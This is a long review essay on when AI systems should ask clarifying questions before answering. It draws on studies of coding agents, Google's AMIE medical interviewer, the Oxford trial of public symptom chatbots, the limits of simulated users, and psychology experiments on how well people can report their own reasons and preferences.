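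The agents stopped asking too soon. They had no limit on the number of questions, yet in typical conversations they ended with full information on only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the original request. Perhaps they had the difficulty Taylor's librarians described, of needing to know a subject in order to know what to ask about it.

Agents did worse when they could keep asking during the work. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up their earlier assumptions with what the client told them later. This fits the evidence that models do worse when instructions arrive piece by piece. Human freelancers in the original jobs also learned most of the details early. On average, 69% of the requirements that emerged after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation.

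The experiment provides little evidence about whether agents ask on their own initiative, because they were instructed to ask. The client was also unusually reliable, because it was a language model with the complete requirements and a second model checked every reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and about 300 of those were wrong. A real client has no such checker and may not have decided what the software should do.

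### Answering first, and guessing from history

A system can also answer immediately and let the user correct it. This works well if the user can see what is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that a tenant who wanted money off notices that the email doesn't mention it, and let *d* be the cost of fixing the email. Answering first is then worth

0.7 + 0.3 × *q* × (1 − *d*)

If every such tenant notices and a fix subtracts 0.2, answering first is worth 0.94. Asking first is worth 0.85 if replies are right 90% of the time and the question subtracts 0.05, so the system should write the email without asking. If only one in five notices, answering first is worth about 0.75 and asking is better. Starting with a draft therefore works better for a poem than for the boiler email, because anyone can see when a poem is too long. For a large software project, *d* may be a day's work.

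Stating an assumption makes the mistake easier to notice. The email could come with a note: "I've assumed you only want the repair. If you'd also like money off the rent, I can add that." The tenant can read this in a few seconds, and tenants who had not thought of the rent learn that they could ask. In the study by Wen and colleagues, stated assumptions did not seem to help. In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that had noticed nothing. But agents probably state assumptions mostly when the question is hard to interpret, which would lower the scores anyway. The study also scored only the first report, so it could not measure the main benefit of a stated assumption, which comes when the user reads it and objects.

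A chatbot can offer several versions of a short answer instead of asking a question, but few users would want four versions of a 30-page report. For example, it can name all three actresses who played Annie in less time than it takes to ask which film the user means. A tenant could also easily read two draft emails to the landlord, though seeing the one about the rent may make them start to want the money.

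OpenAI's published rules for its models leave open when a model should ask. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 edition, lists a rule to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The rule is a guideline, which OpenAI lets developers and users override. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gives examples of good replies that include a question. In one, the model sympathizes with a lonely user and asks, "What would help you most right now?" In another, a user wants the model's opinion on affirmative action, and the model offers several perspectives and then asks, "Why do you ask?", which is close to the blunt question that librarians learn to avoid. Anthropic is firmer, at least about agents. It says that it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to train their models to do the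 same.

A system can also guess the goal from what it knows about users in general, or about this one. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show that guessing from users in general works worse for people with minority tastes. In their model, users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, and each user occasionally departs from the group's taste. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an email involves ten choices of style. 70% of users usually prefer long, polite emails, the other 30% usually prefer short, direct ones, and everyone departs from their group's taste on one choice in ten. A system that never asks will write everyone a long, polite email, and on average it will get one choice wrong for the majority and nine for the minority.

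Now suppose the system asks about one choice, such as whether to open with a greeting, and infers the other nine from the reply. Both groups would then get about 1.6 wrong choices on average. The minority gets a much better email than before, while the majority has to answer a question and gets a slightly worse one. If answering a question is as bad for a user as one wrong choice, as Park and colleagues assume, asking is still better on average. But a company that judged the change by how many users liked it would probably drop the question, since 70% are worse off.

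A record of the user's earlier conversations could avoid this trade-off, and Park and colleagues note that chatbot companies have begun to save such data. The record is probably most useful for standards that people take for granted, such as how formal their emails are. It is less useful when the goal is new. If a tenant has always written friendly messages to the landlord, the record will suggest another friendly message, even if the boiler has just broken down for the first time and the tenant now needs a firmer one.

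## Language models that take a medical history

Computers were interviewing patients long before language models existed. *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009* credits the American doctor Warner Slack and colleagues with pioneering the practice in 1966. In *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, Zakim, Braun and colleagues (2008) compared the histories that doctors and a computer program took from the same 45 hospital patients in Stuttgart, and concluded that a program can gather more complete and detailed histories. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making*, which made a similar comparison of histories from 410 emergency patients with chest pain, attributes the gaps in doctors' histories to lack of time and how much they would need to know. *Preserving Patient Stories* lists topics that doctors often skip, including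 mental health, sexual history, living conditions and medicines bought without a prescription.

The Stuttgart program identified the patient's main complaint and chose its questions according to the patient's answers. But a program like this can ask only questions that someone wrote in advance. Dizziness, for example, can mean spinning, unsteadiness or feeling faint, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*. The program can offer those three options, but it can't do much with a patient who says that the floor seems to go soft, whereas a language model can ask what the patient means. *Person-based design and evaluation of MIA, a digital medical interview assistant* notes that the older programs had been available for four decades without entering routine care, although they saved time and helped with sensitive subjects such as alcohol. Their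 reliance on prewritten questions may be part of the reason.

### How AMIE chooses its next question

The best-studied medical interviewer built on a language model is Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers built the first version by training PaLM 2, a general language model, on medical exam questions, summaries of patients' notes and about 89,000 transcripts of real consultations. The transcripts covered too few illnesses and were full of slang, interruptions and vague references, so the researchers also trained AMIE on conversations with simulated patients.

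AMIE played every part in these practice conversations. It first used web searches to invent patients with 5,230 different conditions. One copy of the model played the patient, with instructions to answer truthfully, while another played the doctor and a third decided when the conversation was over. A fourth copy, the critic, received the correct diagnosis and suggested improvements to the doctor, which then started again with the same patient. The researchers threw out conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis, trained AMIE on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. Each round produced 11,686 conversations.

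When a patient sends AMIE a message, the system makes three model calls before it replies. Suppose a patient writes that they have had a cough for three weeks:

1. The first call takes stock. It summarises what the patient has said, lists possible diagnoses, notes what is missing, and judges how confident and how urgent the assessment is. The list might include the after-effects of a cold, asthma, pneumonia and a side effect of a blood pressure tablet. The missing facts might include fever, smoking and current medicines.
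2. The second call writes a reply with further questions, such as whether the patient takes anything for blood pressure. It can also recommend urgent care, or present the likely diagnoses if AMIE is confident enough.
3. The third call revises the reply, removing factual errors and repetition and making sure that it shows empathy.

If the patient started a new blood pressure tablet last month, the side effect moves up the list, and the next question can test that explanation. AMIE works like an ask-first chain that restarts after every message, so it can follow up on a reply, unlike Fu and Du's single batch of questions. The model has instructions to ask for information that would improve the list, but Tu and colleagues don't describe any calculation of how much each question would help.

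### Twenty doctors and 159 prepared cases

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with doctors using a format from medical exams, in which trained actors play patients. They used 159 scenarios from Canada, India and the United Kingdom, each with a known diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives. An actor played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without knowing which was which. After each conversation, which lasted up to 20 minutes, AMIE or the doctor listed three to ten likely diagnoses. Three specialists then judged each consultation without knowing who had conducted it.

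AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', whether the researchers counted only the first on the list or all ten. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors on 25 of 26. The format may explain some of AMIE's advantage. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat, and AMIE wrote longer replies, which may have looked more careful and caring.

Tu and colleagues also had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the doctors' conversations. These were about as accurate as the diagnoses it made from its own conversations, and significantly more accurate than the doctors'. So AMIE was about as good as the doctors at gathering information, and its advantage came from interpreting it. The actors wrote about the same number of words to AMIE as to the doctors, and the first ten turns were usually enough for an accurate list of possible diagnoses.

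The actors may have made the questioning look easier than it is. Each scenario contains a limited number of relevant facts, and the actor has studied them, so any competent interviewer can probably learn most of them in 20 minutes. If so, it would be hard to distinguish a good interviewer from an excellent one with this test. AMIE did worse in a separate simulation when the patients had poor English.

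Google has since tested AMIE on cases that continue over three visits (*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, 2025) and in live video consultations (*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, 2026). The video scenarios included visual and audible cues, and examinations that the actor could carry out under guidance, which provide some of the information a text interviewer misses. The patients in both studies were again actors.

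### Real patients in Boston and China

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE on 100 people with urgent but non-emergency appointments at a Boston clinic. It ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models with no extra medical training. Its instructions divided the conversation into five phases: an opening, a history, a check of the provisional diagnoses, an assessment and a chance for questions. Before giving its assessment, AMIE summarised what it had understood and invited corrections. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

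A supervising doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance. Supervisors corrected or added to as many as six conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Doctors found the transcript helpful in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it. In interviews, they described spending less of the visit collecting facts and more of it checking them and discussing what to do.

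Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and decided on a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 88 cases (90%) and at the top in 55 (56%). These figures could be somewhat too high, because 52 of the diagnoses rested, without a confirming test, on the judgement of doctors who may have read AMIE's list beforehand.

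AMIE's confidence was a poor guide to whether it had asked enough questions. Its confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not its diagnosis was right, and neither its stated confidence nor the entropy of its list of possible diagnoses was associated with accuracy. A system that stops asking when its confidence is high would therefore often stop at the wrong time. More questions improved the list in conversations that ended with the right diagnosis, but not in the others.

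Patients liked AMIE, though less than the actors in earlier studies had. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Unlike actors, who have no secrets to protect, patients with these doubts might leave something out.

Two of the 114 people who started a conversation wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking, one a concern related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study excluded both topics, so these patients left it once their goals became clear. Everyone else had come about a single complaint, so it is hard to know how AMIE would handle a patient with several.

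The Boston study had no comparison group, so the title of Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), is rather optimistic. A Chinese trial provides stronger evidence about what happens in the visit. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned patients at two hospitals to see a specialist with or without first talking to a chatbot called PreA. They analysed the results for 2,069 people, some of whom were relatives or carers answering on a patient's behalf.

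The specialist's consultation lasted 3.14 minutes on average for people who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. PreA users also found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), although they knew which group they were in. They had spent about three and a half minutes with PreA, so they spent longer answering questions overall but took less of the specialist's time. Specialists rated PreA's reports as much more useful than the control group's, which is unsurprising because the control reports gave only age and sex. PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so the trial can't show how much the questions contributed.

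Tao and colleagues had earlier trained the same model further on transcripts of local consultations. In simulated tests, this version did worse than the one they designed with patients and staff. They had worried that a chatbot trained on these transcripts would learn the shortcuts busy doctors take. Doctors tend to interrupt patients early, so a system should probably copy the interview that textbooks recommend rather than the one doctors usually conduct.

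### Whether people want questions first

People at home who ask a chatbot about their health have no appointment to prepare for and may just want an answer. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested how such people respond to questions. Google developed a "Wayfinding AI" that asks for context early, and 163 people used versions of it or comparison chatbots to ask their own health questions.

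In the first study, ten people compared two chatbots. One answered immediately and then asked questions, while the other had to ask at least four questions before answering. Eight people preferred the one that asked first, and some said that it felt more like talking to a doctor. The second study used a version that answered and asked questions in the same message. Only one of ten participants answered its questions directly. The answers were long and the questions could appear anywhere in them, so people overlooked the questions or took them as rhetorical. One participant said, "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about."

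The researchers then tried showing the questions in the main column of the screen and the best answer so far in a column beside it. This avoids choosing between asking first and answering first, because the user can read a provisional answer and see what would improve it. For example, a tenant could look at the draft email to the landlord while answering a question about the rent.

The largest study compared the Wayfinding AI with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 130 people used both for at least three minutes, in random order and without knowing which was which. The ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the Wayfinding AI nearly always asked something specific, such as whether the person had recently had an infection, surgery or an injury. In a direct comparison, people preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions,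 how well it tailored answers to their situation and how well it understood their goals. They had no clear preference on efficiency, help in achieving their goals, or which chatbot they would use next time.

These results show that people will answer questions and tend to like the conversation. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether anyone's health improved, and the researchers told participants not to act on what they read. The two chatbots also had different screen layouts, so the questions may not account for all of the difference. People who wanted to know the cause of a symptom had longer conversations with the Wayfinding AI than with the ordinary chatbot (4.96 turns versus 3.29). Its conversations about other subjects, such as diets or treatments, were not longer. Some participants in the second study preferred the ordinary chatbot because they wanted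 an overview and did not need narrower questions.

### Whether models know what to ask

A model may guess the right diagnosis from the first message, so a correct diagnosis doesn't prove that its questions were good. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, cites MediQ, an earlier medical benchmark in which a fairly small model gets 60% to 70% of cases right without asking anything. The researchers, from Harvard and Google DeepMind, built a benchmark in which guessing doesn't work and every necessary question is known in advance.

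One of their maths problems includes these two equations, in simplified notation:

*T* = 3 × *C*
*Z* = *T* − *X* − *Y*

The model is given that *Y* is 25 and has to find *Z*, for which it needs both *C* and *X*. If *C* is 40, then *T* is 120, but *Z* could still be almost anything. If *X* is also 30, then *Z* must be 65. The problem is underspecified to degree two because the smallest set of facts that settles the answer has two items. The researchers use the same starting information with different hidden values, so a model can't do well by always giving the most likely answer.

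The full test has 5,251 problems in maths, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Models usually detected that something was missing but underestimated how much. Even when the researchers told them how many facts they needed, they often failed to name the right ones if there were two or more. They also tended to stop asking before they had enough information to solve the problem, much like the coding agents that questioned a client about software. A poor first question did little harm as long as the model kept looking for the missing facts.

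The medical problems come from diagnostic guidelines, in which one answer determines the next question. For example, if a patient with arm pain says it is worst in the hand, the next question is whether the fingers change colour in the cold. If they don't, the next is whether a finger clicks or catches when it bends, and a yes suggests trigger finger. If the pain were worst in the forearm, the question about colour would be irrelevant. Models that asked the necessary questions in the wrong order reached fewer correct diagnoses, even when they eventually had all the facts.

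Models also generally did better when they asked a few questions, read the replies and asked again than when they asked the same number of questions all at once. A system that asks in rounds can still combine the replies into one brief before it answers, which avoids the drop in performance that Laban and colleagues found in long conversations.

### What a prepared case and a diagnosis provide

AMIE has gathered enough information for good diagnoses from both actors and real patients. It is less clear whether a model can find out what a person came for. Sorin and Klang reviewed studies of AI systems that question patients before a visit and found none showing that these systems help clinicians identify the patient's main concern more accurately. Some tests supply the main complaint at the start.

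Consultations with actors lack several of the difficulties doctors face with real patients. The actor knows which illness the scenario describes, won't confuse last week with last month unless the script calls for it, and isn't secretly hoping to avoid antidepressants, as the lorry driver was. In Boston, the patients were real, but AMIE had instructions to leave treatment decisions to the doctor. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether AMIE could have learned which treatments patients would refuse, the part of a consultation closest to finding out a goal.

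In medicine, the questioning can also be checked against a diagnosis. AMIE's critic had the diagnosis, so it could correct the practice doctor, and the researchers could discard conversations that missed it. Guidelines describe which facts distinguish one illness from another, and a later blood test or scan may show whether a diagnosis was right. A chatbot could keep a similar list of possible goals for the boiler email, but it would have no guideline for telling them apart and no later test to show which goal the tenant had at the start.

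Sorin and Klang propose a way to test medical systems that depends less on the diagnosis. As in the "something else" trial, researchers would ask patients beforehand what they wanted to discuss, then check whether each concern came up in the conversation and reached the summary. This would distinguish questions the system never asked from answers it lost or changed, as when "I think this is anxiety" becomes "symptoms caused by anxiety". The same test could work for other requests if people can state their concerns beforehand, but the tenant might well have mentioned only the email about the boiler and not the concern behind it.

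## When members of the public consult a chatbot about symptoms

Google built AMIE to interview patients and first tested it on actors who had studied their parts. Someone with a terrible headache is more likely to type a sentence or two into an ordinary chatbot that has no instructions to take a medical history. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They separately measured what the chatbot could work out when given all the facts, what it told the user, and what the user concluded, so their trial shows where information was lost.

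### The Oxford trial

The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten short scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Every scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to choose what to mention.

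They then chose which health service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

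Three groups consulted a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group provided 600 answers.

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of at most about 48%, so people with a search engine also failed more than half the time. All four groups were about equally good at choosing a service. They chose correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

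### Lost on the way to the chatbot, and on the way back

The models did much better on their own when the researchers gave them the full scenarios and the same two questions, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model read the full scenario itself | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
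| The participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Performance dropped from the first row to the second because the model had only what participants typed. It dropped again in the third row because participants left out conditions that the chatbot had mentioned. Command R+ ranked last when given the scenarios directly and first in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between the models are small, but they suggest that users don't always reach better conclusions with a chatbot that does better in conversation.

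Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. The researchers don't say how many of the seven were answering a question, so the sample shows little about how well questions work.

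One participant with the gallstones scenario told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion. Two others had the scenario about the bleed around the brain and consulted GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* report, quotes both conversations. One participant described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other described the same symptoms but said that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care.

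The messages in this pair, which Bean and colleagues present as an extreme case of inconsistent advice, differ in an important fact. A doctor would have asked the first participant how quickly the headache came on. GPT-4o still made a mistake, because both messages mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and its reply to the second participant treated them as warning signs.

Missing facts explain only part of why the chatbots did worse in conversations with participants. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it gave too much weight to a single term that was not central to the scenario, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which a chatbot can answer without naming any other cause.

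### What better questions could have repaired

The participants most likely left facts out because they did not know which ones mattered. Every fact was on the page in front of them, so they did not have to remember when the pain began or work out how they felt. Good questions can make up for this lack of knowledge, because someone who has never heard that a sudden headache is dangerous can still say how theirs started.

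Some participants may also have left out facts to save effort, since they were paid £2.25 and weren't ill. One withheld facts to test the chatbot's suggestions against them later. Questions would probably have drawn out these facts too. Real patients have more reason to be thorough but have to rely on memory, so the trial can't show whether they would leave out more or less than the participants did.

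Asking questions before answering would help much less with users' failure to pick out the relevant conditions from what the chatbot told them. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. When asked to justify their choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

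By a rough estimate, better questions would have helped participants less than naming the relevant conditions the chatbots already mentioned. On average, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 68.6% of conversations, and participants named one at most about half as often. Perfect questions might have raised the 68.6% to the 94.9% that the models achieved with the full scenario. If participants had still named a relevant condition about half as often as the chatbots mentioned one, they would have succeeded in about 48% of cases, roughly the same as people with a search engine. If the questioning had stayed the same but participants had named a relevant condition whenever the chatbot mentioned one, they would have succeeded in about 69%.

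The 48% could be too low, because a model with all the facts might offer fewer possibilities and explain them better. It could also be too high, since some participants probably thought of the right condition without the chatbot's help. Either way, improving only the system's questions would do little to solve the larger of the two problems.

People may also want to make the final decision themselves. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports from interviews that users of symptom apps and language models tend to let the technology gather and analyse information, but combine it and decide for themselves. A chatbot that gives these users three possible conditions without explaining how to tell them apart leaves them to do the part they are least prepared for. Similarly, if a chatbot asked the tenant with the broken boiler all the right questions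 but listed a rent reduction as the fourth of five options, the tenant might still send an email asking only for a repair.

Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right service in only 56.3% of cases, a problem that neither clarifying questions nor clearer answers can solve. They were less accurate at choosing a service than at naming the illness, although whether to call an ambulance usually matters more to a patient than the illness's name. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, reports similar accuracy, with 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for people without medical training.

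### Simulated patients did better and predicted little

Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it a scenario and the two questions, and had it consult one of the three chatbots. They did this ten times for each combination of scenario and chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right service in 57.3%, well above the human participants on both. This gap would be tolerable if it were constant and both groups struggled with the same scenarios. To check, the researchers fitted a line through the results for the ten scenarios for each chatbot. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people did too. For the choice of service, the slopes were between 0.20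 and 0.33, so a ten-point difference among simulated patients predicted a difference of only two or three points among people. For naming a condition, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01, which indicates no relationship. With so few scenarios, the margins of error on the slopes reach 0.5, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

The simulated patients were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or none did.

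GPT-4o's own medical knowledge probably explains much of the difference. It can name a relevant condition from these scenarios about 95% of the time, and telling it to play someone with no medical knowledge is unlikely to suppress all of that. A simulated patient may therefore mention the key symptom without being asked and recognise the right suggestion when the chatbot makes it, both of which human participants had trouble doing.

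Two studies of customer-service agents found the same problem outside medicine and with models other than GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style, and showed little of the frustration or vagueness of real users. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people, and the simulated users also gave kinder feedback. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for shopping tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made moderately difficult tasks look too easy and the hardest ones too hard, so researchers can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed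 amount. The simulated users were also the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American English.

Much of the evidence for asking questions first comes from simulated users, including Fu and Du's test of their prompt and the experiment in which coding agents questioned a client. These studies show how much a question helps when the user knows the answer, gives it willingly and understands the system's response. A system that asks questions depends on the user's cooperation far more than one that answers immediately, so an overly cooperative simulated user will tend to favour the system that asks. This bias can remain even when both systems are tested with the same simulated user, although researchers often hope that such comparisons cancel out the simulator's faults. Deng and colleagues' training on information gain, for example, improved results by only two or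 three percentage points, and that improvement might not hold with a different simulator, let alone with real customers.

Simulated users can still be useful despite the Oxford result, which compares scenarios. Researchers more often want to know which of several methods works best, and in two of Li and colleagues' three tasks, simulated users ranked the methods much as people did. Simulated users are probably good enough for ruling out methods that fail even with a cooperative user.

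### Whether newer chatbots ask, and whether it helps

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using chatbots that had no instructions to interview users. OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o they used. A company spokesperson told the *New York Times* that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question, but the newspaper's report does not give the baseline rate.

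In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues sent four scripted cases to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). Each case opened with a message that sounded fairly ordinary, such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and the danger emerged only later. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. In 8 of the 12, it also asked at least three questions relevant to how urgent the problem was. The models often put these questions in the same message as the advice. In the study by Sayres and colleagues, only one participant in ten directly answered questions that arrived this way.

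When the researchers added an instruction to ask questions first, all 12 opening replies included at least three relevant questions and none gave self-care advice. The models still missed some of the most important questions. One scripted patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or medicines in its first reply, and none did without it. Like the Oxford participants, this patient had the relevant fact but no reason to think it relevant.

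The experiment is small, with one run per combination and no human users, but a larger test had a similar result. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models reconstructed medical conversations and judged what each did next. When the right step was to ask for more information, models given a short instruction did so only 33.5% of the time.

Tests without human users can also exaggerate the danger. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a newer OpenAI product on 60 written cases. According to Hua and colleagues, in more than half of the emergencies it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to the emergency department. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) notes that the test required the model to pick one of four letters and did not allow clarifying questions. A chatbot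 that would normally have asked about the patient's breathing had to answer without that information.

The strongest evidence that questions help real patients comes from a Google study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to consult one of five versions of a chatbot about their own symptoms. One version let the user lead the conversation. Two covered the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the pain started and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. For 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's first five suggestions.

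The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the one that let the user lead, and each was individually more accurate. The standard questions led to the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases and the chatbot's own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the four showed its best guesses after every message and kept asking, so a chatbot doesn't have to withhold an answer until the interview ends. The study's main weakness is that fewer than one user in ten reported a diagnosis. Some of them had the diagnosis before they started, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

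This trial supports the idea that questions can recover facts that users would otherwise leave out, and its participants were describing their own illnesses. The researchers scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses but did not test what users concluded from it. A user could have seen the correct diagnosis listed third and still believed the first. Answering careful questions may also lead people to trust the chatbot's answer more than they should.

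*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions that took users through the steps of preparing for a doctor's appointment. Researchers invited 5,960 American adults to take part. Users of the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. However, the trial did not repeat the Oxford test of what people believed was wrong with them, so it does not show whether users who felt prepared had understood correctly.

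Hua and colleagues' instruction requires the model, when it recommends medical care, to write a short summary that the patient can read out to a doctor or a telephone helpline. This step might keep information from being lost when the patient passes it on. The models wrote a summary in 10 of the 12 combinations of case and model with the instruction, and in none without it. A doctor could learn about the skipped insulin from such a summary even if the patient still thinks the problem is food poisoning, although it helps only patients who decide to call.

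## What people can report about their own reasons and preferences

An honest reply can still mislead. Many participants in the Oxford trial left out symptoms because they did not know which facts mattered, and patients often misremember when their symptoms began. People can also be wrong about why they made a choice, or have no settled preference to report.

The tenant with the broken boiler, for example, might say they want a friendly email because they dislike conflict, when the real reason is worry about the lease. If the chatbot asks whether they would rather have £200 back or stay on good terms with the landlord, they may have to make up their mind on the spot.

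Good questions can bring out missing facts, and records can correct some faulty memories. Mistaken reasons and unsettled preferences are harder to detect because there is usually no record to check them against. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied both in experiments where the researcher knows something about a choice that the person making it does not.

### The reasons people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't say what influenced a choice. In one demonstration, an interviewer showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the one furthest to the left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer suggested that position might have influenced them, nearly everyone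 denied it.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", then named the first detergent that came to mind. Word pairs like this one raised the share of students who gave the intended answer, here Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. The students could still remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

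People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib, which made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

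This last result is central to Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They thought that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. On this view, people are right when the real cause happens to seem plausible.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said that Tide was well known may have named a real influence, even if the word pair also influenced the answer. The studies therefore show that people can be badly wrong about what influences them, but not how often this happens.

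### Explaining a choice they did not make

The stocking study shows a pattern across a group, but it can't identify any one shopper whose reasons were wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) solved this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter showed a participant photographs of two women, asked which was more attractive, and slid the chosen photograph across the table. In some rounds, the experimenter then asked why the participant had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden second card to give the participant the photograph they had rejected.

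The 120 participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but it made no difference whether the two women looked alike.

Raters who did not know which explanations were for the wrong face found them no different from the others in confidence, detail or emotion. Some participants named a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others described the face they had really chosen, for example by saying they liked her smile while looking at a woman who wasn't smiling. Many replies were general enough to fit either face. A follow-up study, *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006), also found very few differences between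 the reasons people gave for real and switched choices.

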